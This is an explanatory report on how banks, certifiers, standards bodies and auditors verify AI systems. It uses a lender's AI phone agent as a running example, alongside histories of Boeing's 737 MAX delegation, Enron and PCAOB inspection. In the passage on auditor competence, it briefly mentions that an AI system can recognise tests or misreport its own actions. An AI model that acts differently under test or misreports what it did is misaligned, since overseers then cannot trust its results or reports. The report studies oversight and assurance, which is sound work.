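| Legal force | Guidance, which examiners long treated as binding | Guidance; non-compliance alone brings no supervisory criticism |
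| Banks it is aimed at | Banks of all sizes, with lighter expectations for those that make little use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model and its use |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | People independent enough to stay objective; rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
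| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The law firm Davis Polk calls the new wording on enforcement a deliberate departure from how examiners had used the old guidance. American Banker reported that Congress's audit office had concluded that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule. The $30 billion threshold is also a large change, since fewer than a hundred of the country's more than 4,000 banks are that big. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, had not expected the 2011 guidance to apply to banks with under $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or risky (FDIC, 2024).

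Internal validation has failed even with the older guidance in place. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan's chief investment office adopted a new model of how much it could lose in a day. The bank had a written policy and a model review group, but its own inquiry, published in 2013, found that the office had rushed the reviewers who were supposed to challenge it, and that they may have missed flaws as a result. Staff ran the model by copying and pasting between spreadsheets. One formula divided by a sum instead of the intended average, which probably halved the volatility it calculated. The office's measured risk fell by about half, back under its limit, and the office went on to lose more than $6 billion.

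### Validating something a vendor built

The lender did not build its agent, and the vendor may refuse to share the code or the training data. The same principles still apply under SR 26-2. Sound practice is for a bank to learn what it can about a vendor model's design, data and performance, have its own staff or outsiders validate the model, and then keep checking its results. A bank that customises the model should also document, justify and evaluate the changes. For the lender, that would cover its written policy, its instructions to the agent and the link to its customer records, which are the parts the vendor is least able to attest to.

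Regulators may soon ask less of banks when they check their suppliers. In September 2026 they proposed new guidance on third parties, which Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) summarises. Banks would still answer for their suppliers, but if a young technology firm can't share some information or won't allow site visits, a bank could decide that other factors make up for it. Banks could also consider the findings of auditors and consultants, or take part in a standard-setting organisation. The guidance would be non-binding, and comments are open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026).

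### The gap where the phone agent sits

SR 26-2 covers complex methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, including AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to the lender's default model but not to the phone agent. As of early December, the regulators do not appear to have issued the request for information on AI that the OCC promised in April.

Some guidance has appeared since, though only for examiners. In November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. The US government has called AI "super intelligence" since an executive order earlier that autumn. Banks are not expected to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). They will surely still read it. State regulators have also given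 their examiners a set of questions and risk tiers, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

The OCC (2026) ties the strength of a bank's controls to what could happen if the system fails. A simple rules-based program that can start payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes how the older validation principles might apply to newer systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to systems that give different answers to the same question, or that a vendor updates continuously. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

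Conceptual soundness is hard to judge in a language model, but monitoring carries over fairly easily. The analogy is weakest for outcomes analysis. A default appears in the bank's accounts whether or not anyone looks for it, but when the agent fails to pass on a hardship case, the record shows only a short, polite call. The lender therefore has to produce the outcome data itself by having people read and label calls, which creates problems of sampling and grading.

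### What happens to a bank that validates badly

A bank employee who falsifies records to deceive a regulator commits a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 30 years. A thin or complacent validation file carries much less risk, and that risk fell further in 2026.

Under SR 26-2, regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound practice". The OCC and the FDIC have since narrowed the definition of an unsafe or unsound practice. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a rule in force since 2 November defines it as imprudent conduct that is likely to cause material harm to the bank's finances, poses a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, or has already done such damage. Similar limits now apply to a "matter requiring attention", an examiner's formal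 demand that a bank fix a problem. Examiners may also issue one for a violation of banking law (Morgan Lewis, 2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

This means that rules that look equally important can have different consequences for the lender. If the agent leaks account data, it may break privacy law, and the examiner can demand a remedy. If the agent overlooks half of all hardship cases, it breaks the lender's policy, but it may break no law and cost the lender very little. An examiner would then have weak grounds for formal criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the new, higher bar for criticism because of growing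 risks from AI. Although sanctions are weaker, regulators are still asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

### Why let firms vouch for themselves at all

The best argument for attestation by the vendor or the firm that uses the system is that they know the most about the system and its use. The vendor has seen the failed tests as well as the successful ones, and knows what it changed last week. A lender that uses the system knows what its policy was meant to achieve and which customers tend to ring. An outside assessor spends the first weeks of an engagement learning some of this, and may never learn the rest.

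Attestation by the vendor is also faster. If the vendor updates its model every month, a certifier that needs three months will always describe a version that is no longer in use, whereas the vendor can rerun 3,000 staged calls overnight. The cost is low because the staff and the test environment already exist. Even the cheapest level of outside audit that Brundage and colleagues describe for frontier developers would cost several hundred thousand dollars.

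Self-attestation also keeps responsibility with one organization. A bank that validates its own agent can't easily tell its supervisor that it trusted someone else's certificate. Legislators seem to find these arguments persuasive, since even the EU's AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems assess themselves.

### Boeing's deputies

The most thoroughly investigated test of these arguments comes from aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down when it detected too steep an angle. Boeing employees had approved much of the design on the government's behalf.

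The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design, and has used private deputies for decades. Since 2009 Boeing has held an authorisation under which it picks and pays employees to act for the agency. For each part of a design, a certification plan lists the rules that apply and how the company will show compliance. The FAA keeps some plans for its own engineers. On the others, Boeing's deputies review the evidence and sign the finding of compliance. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA delegated 79 of the 91 plans for the 737 MAX. An FAA office of some 40 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who had this role across the company.

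On paper, this arrangement is much stronger than a software vendor's declaration. The deputies owed a legal duty to the regulator, worked under detailed public rules, and knew that a mistake could kill people. The company also stood to lose billions from a crash.

The process broke down because safety information did not reach everyone at the FAA who needed it. Early documents described an MCAS that could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they had not known. Investigators for the House transport committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and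 judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within about four seconds. Several deputies knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the deputies who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Although others blamed delegation, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged in January 2020 that the delegation system worked and should stay. The FAA's acting head had told the Senate that bringing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments and through separate groups, so nobody there could easily see what MCAS had become. The FAA's own engineers might have missed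 the danger too, but they had less chance of finding it when Boeing and its deputies largely decided what they saw.

The legal penalties came late, in January 2021, when Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. Most of the money was compensation for airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

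Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves each new deputy at companies that make large airliners. Deputies may speak to the agency directly, and a supervisor who interferes with their work faces civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must also review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a finding on a new critical feature.

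An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising how the deputies were managed, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

### When a firm's own attestation is credible

A firm's claim about its own AI system deserves more weight if someone else could prove it wrong. For example, the firm could state that version 4.2 never disclosed account data too early in 3,000 staged calls, and keep the scripts, the transcripts and the grader's error rates on file. Others could test that claim, unlike a general statement such as "Our agent complies with the bank's policies." The firm should also report any tests it ran but left out of the count.

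Someone outside the firm has to check some of the calls, but not all of them. Suppose an outsider rereads 150 calls chosen at random from those the firm marked as compliant. If the firm wrongly cleared 2% of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. If it wrongly cleared 0.1%, the chance is only 14%. A day or two of reading is enough to make careless or dishonest marking risky for the firm, but it adds little evidence about rare violations. The outsider must choose the calls, because the firm would be tempted to pick ones that make it look good.

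The people inside the firm who validate the agent need the power to stop its launch, pay that doesn't depend on the launch date, and a way to reach the supervisor without going through their manager. Expertise didn't protect JPMorgan's reviewers or Boeing's deputies from pressure. A small lender may have nobody who meets these conditions. SR 26-2 allows it to hire an outside validator, but the lender would still choose and pay that person.

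The firm must also stand to lose more from a false statement than it gains. A vendor can show this by putting its test results in the contract as a warranty and exempting that warranty from the usual cap on damages. If the vendor refuses, the lender has some evidence that it doubts the results. A named executive could take responsibility for the file when the lender itself signs off. Under the 2026 rules, however, the executive has little to fear from an examiner unless the agent breaks the law or threatens the bank's finances.

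Self-attestation is safest where people will notice mistakes without looking for them. If staff read an AI tool's draft letters before sending them, they will notice when the drafts get worse, and the lender's own approval is probably enough. If the agent reads out a balance to an impostor, the customer may complain once the money is gone. But a borrower who got an explanation of late fees when they should have been transferred to a person is unlikely to know that the lender had a hardship rule.

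## Standards bodies and the accreditation of certifiers

A lender's own approval is least reliable where customers won't notice a mistake, so someone outside the lender has to look for it. The oldest system of outside checks developed around technical standards. Standards bodies such as ISO write the criteria. Certification bodies, most of them private companies, check whether firms meet them and issue certificates. Accreditation bodies examine the certification bodies.

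ISO does not certify anyone, so an "ISO certificate" always comes from another organisation. BSI, however, is both Britain's national standards body and a commercial certifier. In November 2025 BSI announced that it was the first certifier accredited by both the British and the Dutch accreditation bodies for ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI. It also described the AI certification market as crowded.

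Accreditation starts with a review of the certifier's documents. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's accreditation body, lists every requirement for a certifier of AI management systems. Beside each requirement, the certifier notes where its procedures address it, and NABCB's assessors record whether they agree. Assessors also watch the certifier's auditors at work, and the certifier's clients must give the assessors access. Accreditation bodies also review each other. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, has finished its pilot for ISO/IEC 42001 and is taking applications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

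A certifier can usually sell certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should check that a certificate names an accreditor. Even with accreditation, the accreditor and the certifier both check an organisation's procedures, and neither has to test the AI system itself, for example by calling a lender's phone line.

### How a firm gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation that develops or uses AI to have a policy, objectives, responsible staff, risk assessments, monitoring and a way to correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs and assessing a system's effects on people. The organisation decides which controls it needs and explains its choices in a "statement of applicability".

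The firm also proposes what the certificate will cover. The lender could choose all its AI systems, only the phone agent, or only its credit models. According to NABCB, the certifier must ensure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The risk assessment must also cover outside services the system depends on, such as the vendor's servers. These rules stop the lender from leaving awkward parts of a system out of scope, but they don't require it to include every system it owns. A lender with a certificate for its credit models could truthfully advertise it even if no one had examined the phone agent.

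The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the firm's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they use interviews, observation and samples of records to check whether the firm does what the documents describe. The firm knows the dates in advance and can object to individual auditors.

People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. The firm must first correct any major nonconformity, but it needs only an acceptable plan to correct a minor one, so a newly certified firm may still have known faults. Auditors return for a surveillance visit at least once a year and reassess the whole system in the third year, before the certificate expires. They can also visit at short notice, for instance after a complaint.

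### What the certificate would establish about the phone agent

Stage 2 is meant to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". This sounds close to certifying governance behaviour, since the lender's policy includes the rule about hardship cases. An auditor might ask for the March call reviews, find that staff had spotted 12 borrowers whom the agent should have transferred, and check that somebody then changed the agent's instructions. That would be good evidence that the lender supervises its agent.

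An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be poor evidence of how often an AI agent fails. The standard sets no maximum violation rate and no minimum number of test calls. A lender whose agent mishandled 5% of hardship calls could pass if it had noticed the problem and was working on it. Even if the auditor read 20 hardship calls, which the standard does not require, all 20 would look fine about 36% of the time.

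Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit", and the certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products. A vendor that advertised a "42001-certified agent" would break its agreement with the certifier.

Outsiders also see little of what the auditors found. The certifier will tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but it keeps the audit report confidential unless the client agrees to release it. A lender choosing a vendor should therefore ask the vendor for the report and the statement of applicability. A customer can complain to the certifier about a certified lender, and the certifier must then consider whether the lender's management system works. The certifier, the lender and the customer decide together whether to publish the outcome.

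### What auditors must know, and what they may not sell

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and recent experience auditing other management systems. A team leader must have taken part in at least three audits of AI management systems. Few people had done so when the standard appeared, so experience with information-security audits counts instead for up to two years. Each team member must know the risks of the client's industry, and the team as a whole must understand data science, bias and impact assessment.

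One year's experience with AI is a low requirement for someone judging a system that can recognise tests or misreport its own actions. But it is probably adequate for the job the standard describes, which is to check whether a firm manages its AI systems.

The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits under any name. It may not outsource the certification audit. It must carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers breaches of organisational duties and is expressly not product liability insurance, so it might not compensate a customer who lost money because the agent leaked an account balance.

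The client still chooses the certifier and pays its fees, as Ghanem and Al-Bander note is the case for most third-party audits of algorithms. In their terms, ISO/IEC 42006 deals with who controls the auditor, but not with AI models that the auditor and the client might share or evidence that the client could have altered. An accredited auditor could rely on the vendor's unsigned logs and still follow the rules.

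### Certifying the agent itself

ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories. Both standards set out how a competent certifier or laboratory has to work, whether it examines a toy or an AI phone agent, and neither contains criteria for AI.

| | Management-system certification | Product certification | Laboratory testing |
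|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the assessor | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus 42006 for AI | ISO/IEC 17065 | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| What the assessor examines | The lender's processes | The agent, against a published scheme | The agent, by a stated method |
| What the assessor issues | A certificate for the organisation | A certificate for the product or service | A report of results |
| A typical finding | The lender reviews calls and corrects faults | Version 4.2 meets the scheme's limit on early disclosure | No early disclosure in 3,000 staged calls |
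| What remains open | How the agent behaves | Whether the scheme has the right rules and limits | Whether the result is good enough |

The three can work together. A product certifier could set a limit of one early disclosure per 1,000 calls, have a laboratory test the agent, and then check that the vendor has a process for controlling updates. ISO/IEC (2025) expect such combinations, and allow a product certifier to use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work.

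Accrediting laboratories to ISO/IEC 17025 would be useful because the standard requires them to show that their methods are valid and to evaluate their measurement uncertainty. A laboratory that declares a pass must also document its decision rule, including the risk of passing something that should fail. For the phone agent, the laboratory would have to state the number of calls, how it allowed for similar calls, and the error rates of any AI judge.

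But somebody first has to write the scheme and agree the test methods. Private organisations have begun to do this, for example with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Little in the research is settled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) reviewed audits that examine how an AI system's parts interact with each other, with its surroundings or with other systems. The review started with 4,259 documents and kept 58. Fewer than 5% of these, or at most two papers, referred to an established standard or certification.

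That figure applies only to this type of audit and doesn't show that the audit profession ignores standards. The searches date from November 2024, less than a year after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, and the reviewers left out ISO's own documents. But the lender needs this type of audit, because its agent can lose information about a borrower's hardship when one component hands off to another. The 58 papers contained more than 28 different approaches, and about two-thirds of them proposed a method without applying it. Over half didn't specify who the auditor was. Some that claimed to assess a whole system had measured only the model. A product certifier would therefore have to develop most of its method itself.

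### Whether management certificates improve performance

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have measured its effect across many firms and years. Older standards of the same type have a better record than a sceptic might expect.

In 2005, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American industrial sites. Adjusting for each site's compliance history, they found that sites with ISO 14001, the environmental standard, cut their pollution more than those without it. In 2010, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, half of which had adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard. Adopters were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs didn't. A later study looked at OHSAS 18001, a workplace-safety standard that ISO has since replaced with its own. It found that certified American workplaces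 were already safer before certification and had about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses afterward.

None of these studies randomly assigned certificates, so part of the difference may come from the kind of firm that applies for one. This matters less to a lender choosing a vendor, since a certificate is still informative if all it does is attract careful firms. The effects are also modest averages, so little can be inferred from them about any single firm. In August 2012 a clothing factory in Karachi received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions. About three weeks later a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. The Italian certifier had left the inspection to a local partner, a practice that ISO/IEC 42006 now forbids for AI.

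Factories had to report pollution and injuries to the authorities whether or not they held a certificate, which let researchers compare certified factories with uncertified ones. Nobody collects comparable figures on the hardship cases a phone agent misses, so a similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would be hard to do even in ten years.

### Europe's standards for the AI Act

The EU is writing its own AI standards through JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations of national standards bodies. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management and human oversight. Standards they adopt at the Commission's request are called harmonised standards. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a high-risk AI system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements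 it covers.

Normally, experts in JTC 21 write a draft, and the national bodies vote and comment on it in a public enquiry. After revisions, the national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law before submitting it for citation.

Work on the standards ran late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that delayed drafts could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with any comments held over for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defends this as exceptional and temporary, and points out that the enquiry stayed open to everyone. Still, if a critic found a serious flaw during the enquiry, firms might use the flawed version before the next one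 corrected it.

The quality management standard was the first to finish. Its draft, prEN 18286, was open for enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. It seems to have had a formal vote after all, since CEN's catalogue entry for *EN 18286* (2026) records one closing on 11 June. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication in July, and the Official Journal citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

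EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 both concern an organisation's processes, but they differ mainly in their goals. A firm largely sets its own objectives under ISO/IEC 42001, whereas adamleonsmith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that quality in EN 18286 means compliance with the whole AI Act. According to BSI, the processes EN 18286 covers include testing, technical documentation and the monitoring of systems after sale.

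The other main drafts cover risk management (prEN 18228), logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1), accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2), cybersecurity (prEN 18282), bias (prEN 18283) and data quality (prEN 18284). CEN and CENELEC had published none of these when EN 18286 came out, so the standard for how a provider organises its work came before those that deal more directly with what a system does. Even the full set may not help with the phone agent, because the standards are for high-risk systems. A model that decides who gets a loan is on the Act's high-risk list, but an agent that only answers customers' questions generally isn't.

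### Who gets to write the criteria

Critics of this system object first to who sits on the committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025, of whom 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Taking part requires time and travel, which a large technology firm can manage more easily than a charity for people in debt. The dispute has since reached the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. Its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request to the Commission on 27 November for more openness in the process.

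Defenders reply that the committees are open and need people who have built AI systems. JTC 21 has 17 partner or liaison organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, helped write EN 18286 from the beginning and has welcomed the result, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. These groups can comment on a draft, but only the national bodies can vote on it. A head count of committee members doesn't prove that industry weakened the text, and ANEC's support is some evidence that any weakening wasn't severe. The best evidence would be a public record of who proposed each change and what happened to it, which is a good reason to want more transparency.

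Cost is another complaint. ISO/IEC 42006 sells for 159 Swiss francs (ISO/IEC, 2025), and a firm may need a dozen such documents. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to release the four standards at issue, three of them on toy safety. Standards bodies answer that sales pay for their work and that giving the texts away would make them more dependent on governments or large companies. The funding concern is fair, but a borrower who wants to know what a certificate means shouldn't have to buy the criteria. NABCB's free form already reproduces many of the requirements in ISO/IEC 42006, with no obvious harm.

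The hardest objection concerns value judgements. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that standards bodies would do much of the AI Act's real rule-making, and would have to settle questions about fundamental rights without the legitimacy of a legislature. The lender's hardship rule is a small example of the problem. If the agent transfers every caller who sounds worried about money, it will miss few hardship cases but keep everyone waiting. If it transfers only those who say they can't pay, the queue will be short but some borrowers will get no help. Engineers can measure both error rates, but deciding how many missed borrowers to accept for a shorter queue is a value judgement outside their expertise.

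One reply is that elected institutions keep control, since the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and member states and the European Parliament can object to it. The Commission's review offers some protection in Europe, but ISO/IEC 42001 goes through no such check. Another reply is that a standard can require a firm to set and justify a limit without specifying the number. The committee then avoids making the decision, but the firm chooses the limit it has to meet.

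Standards bodies are well placed to define how to count a violation, how to draw a sample and how to report a judge's errors, because these questions have better and worse technical answers. But a public authority that is accountable for the choice should decide how many missed hardship cases are acceptable. For a lender, the obvious candidate is its supervisor.

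## What financial auditing shows about auditors paid by the firms they audit

Someone has to test whether the agent stays within the limit on missed hardship cases, and the firm that wants the certificate will usually choose and pay the tester. Company auditors have worked on these terms for more than a century. They examine a company's accounts and sign an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present its finances. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, but the company pays for it. Legislators have tried several remedies for this conflict of interest, mostly after scandals, and researchers have measured what a few of them achieved.

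### When it pays to soften a finding

Suppose an auditor finds something that the client would rather keep out of the report. An honest report may cost the auditor the client, and a softened one may bring a penalty if somebody finds out. An auditor who cared only about money would soften the finding when

*q* × *L* > *d* × *F*

Here *L* is the profit the auditor expects from the client in future years, and *q* is how much an honest report raises the chance of dismissal. The risk of softening the report depends on *d*, the chance that somebody detects it, and *F*, what detection would cost the auditor in fines, damages and lost business.

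Suppose a small firm audits the lender's phone agent and expects $150,000 of future profit from the lender. If the firm thinks that failing the agent would bring a 40% chance of dismissal, an honest failing report carries an expected loss of $60,000. If the penalty for a softened report is $500,000 and the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is only $25,000, so the firm makes more by softening the report. The expected penalty matches the expected loss at a 12% chance of detection, and at 15% it rises to $75,000, which makes honesty more profitable. If the chance of detection stays at 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 million for honesty to be more profitable, which may be more than a small audit firm has.

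Most auditors probably never make this calculation, and many would report honestly even if it lost them money. But Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002 that auditors who work closely with a client start to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour without noticing. Fines do little to correct a bias that auditors don't know they have. Weaker ties to the client should reduce both unconscious and deliberate bias.

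### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy-trading company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million. It had moved debts and losses into partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Accounting rules allowed this only if outsiders had put up at least 3% of a partnership's capital, and in one important case they hadn't.

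Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, had approved Enron's accounts every year. In 2000 Enron paid it $52 million, including $27 million for consulting and other work outside the audit. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and Andersen kept it. One partner's notes of the meeting record worries about Enron's aggressive accounting, along with the prospect of fees reaching $100 million a year. When Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, objected to some of Enron's transactions, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the work.

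The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose Enron as a client. The partners who ran the account had much more to lose, and they made most of the decisions. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies in August 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The risk of losing the whole firm had not deterred the partners, presumably because they thought detection very unlikely. Andersen also maintained that Enron had withheld information from it, a problem that no change in fees would solve.

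### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, whose limits on non-audit services reduce *L*. An auditor may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit, though it may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The case for these limits was weaker than it looked after Enron. One 2002 study linked higher consulting fees to more manipulation of earnings, but another found no link between such fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail.

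The Act also requires the lead and reviewing partners to stop working on a client's audit after five years. Rotation weakens personal ties, and it gives partners a reason to leave their files in order, since they know a successor will soon read them. China has a similar rule, and Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found in 2014 that auditors there demanded more corrections in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. But the audit firm keeps the client, so its own *L* stays the same.

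In practice, managers used to choose a listed company's auditor. Since 2002, a committee of independent directors has had to hire, pay and oversee the auditor. This should lower *q*, because those directors have less reason than the managers to punish an embarrassing finding. They still have some reason to, because bad news lowers the value of the company they are responsible for.

The largest change was to *d*. Audit firms had previously reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review around the time Enron collapsed. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms instead. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a levy, so its inspectors don't depend on fees from the firms they inspect.

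### What the inspectors find

Every year, the PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of each firm's audits, read the working papers and question the auditors who did them. Their most serious findings, in which the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it, go into Part I.A of a public report.

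The share of inspected audits with such a finding rose until 2023 and then fell steeply. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the rates for the four largest firms up to 2024, and Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026) gives the latest rates.

| Year of inspection | Four largest firms | All inspected firms |
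|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 38% (39% in earlier reports) |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% |

Rates vary widely around the averages. Jha reports that the rate in 2025 was 58% at foreign firms outside the global networks. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports an even worse rate, 66%, for auditors of brokerage firms.

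These rates don't show how common bad audits are overall, because inspectors pick most audits for their apparent risk and only some at random, as Ho and Flook (2026) explain in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. A finding also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte. The Center for Audit Quality, an association of audit firms, counts one corrected set of accounts among the 312 audits reviewed at large firms in 2025 (*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, 2026). That is more reassuring about the companies than about the auditors, since an auditor who signs without enough evidence may have had an honest client.

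A falling deficiency rate can't prove that inspection improves audits, because the inspectors decide what counts as a deficiency. The best evidence comes from comparing auditors who faced inspection with those who did not. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

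A 2020 study by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett relied on inspection having begun at different times for different auditors and clients. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings once inspection had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study measures audit quality directly, and something else about the countries or the years might explain part of the difference. But the two studies used different methods and outcomes and both found a benefit, so inspection probably does improve audits.

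### Can the 2025 figures be trusted?

Sampling chance does not explain the four largest firms' drop from 20% to 8%. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, puts the odds of a chance result at 1 in 14,000 in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Had the earlier trend continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Ho and Flook.

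Kramer suspects that oversight has become more lenient. Firms see a draft of their report and may contest the findings in private, first before the PCAOB's board and then before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board. The 2025 reports came out months later than the previous year's, and the board approved them on scattered dates, which would be consistent with successful challenges. Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, has said that the board is working to identify what produced the results. While American inspection results improved, the share of inspected audits with findings rose slightly in an international survey of regulators, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. This gives Kramer's suspicion some support, but American firms may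 really have done better than others.

The PCAOB's disciplinary actions also fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and its fines halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board's previous chair, Erica Williams, was forced out that July. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 cases about audits before she left and five afterwards, with more than 98% of the fines in the earlier group. The average fine therefore fell from around $600,000 to around $60,000. Five cases are too few to show that the board has adopted a policy of smaller fines. But a $60,000 fine would deter the phone agent's auditor in our example only if detection were certain.

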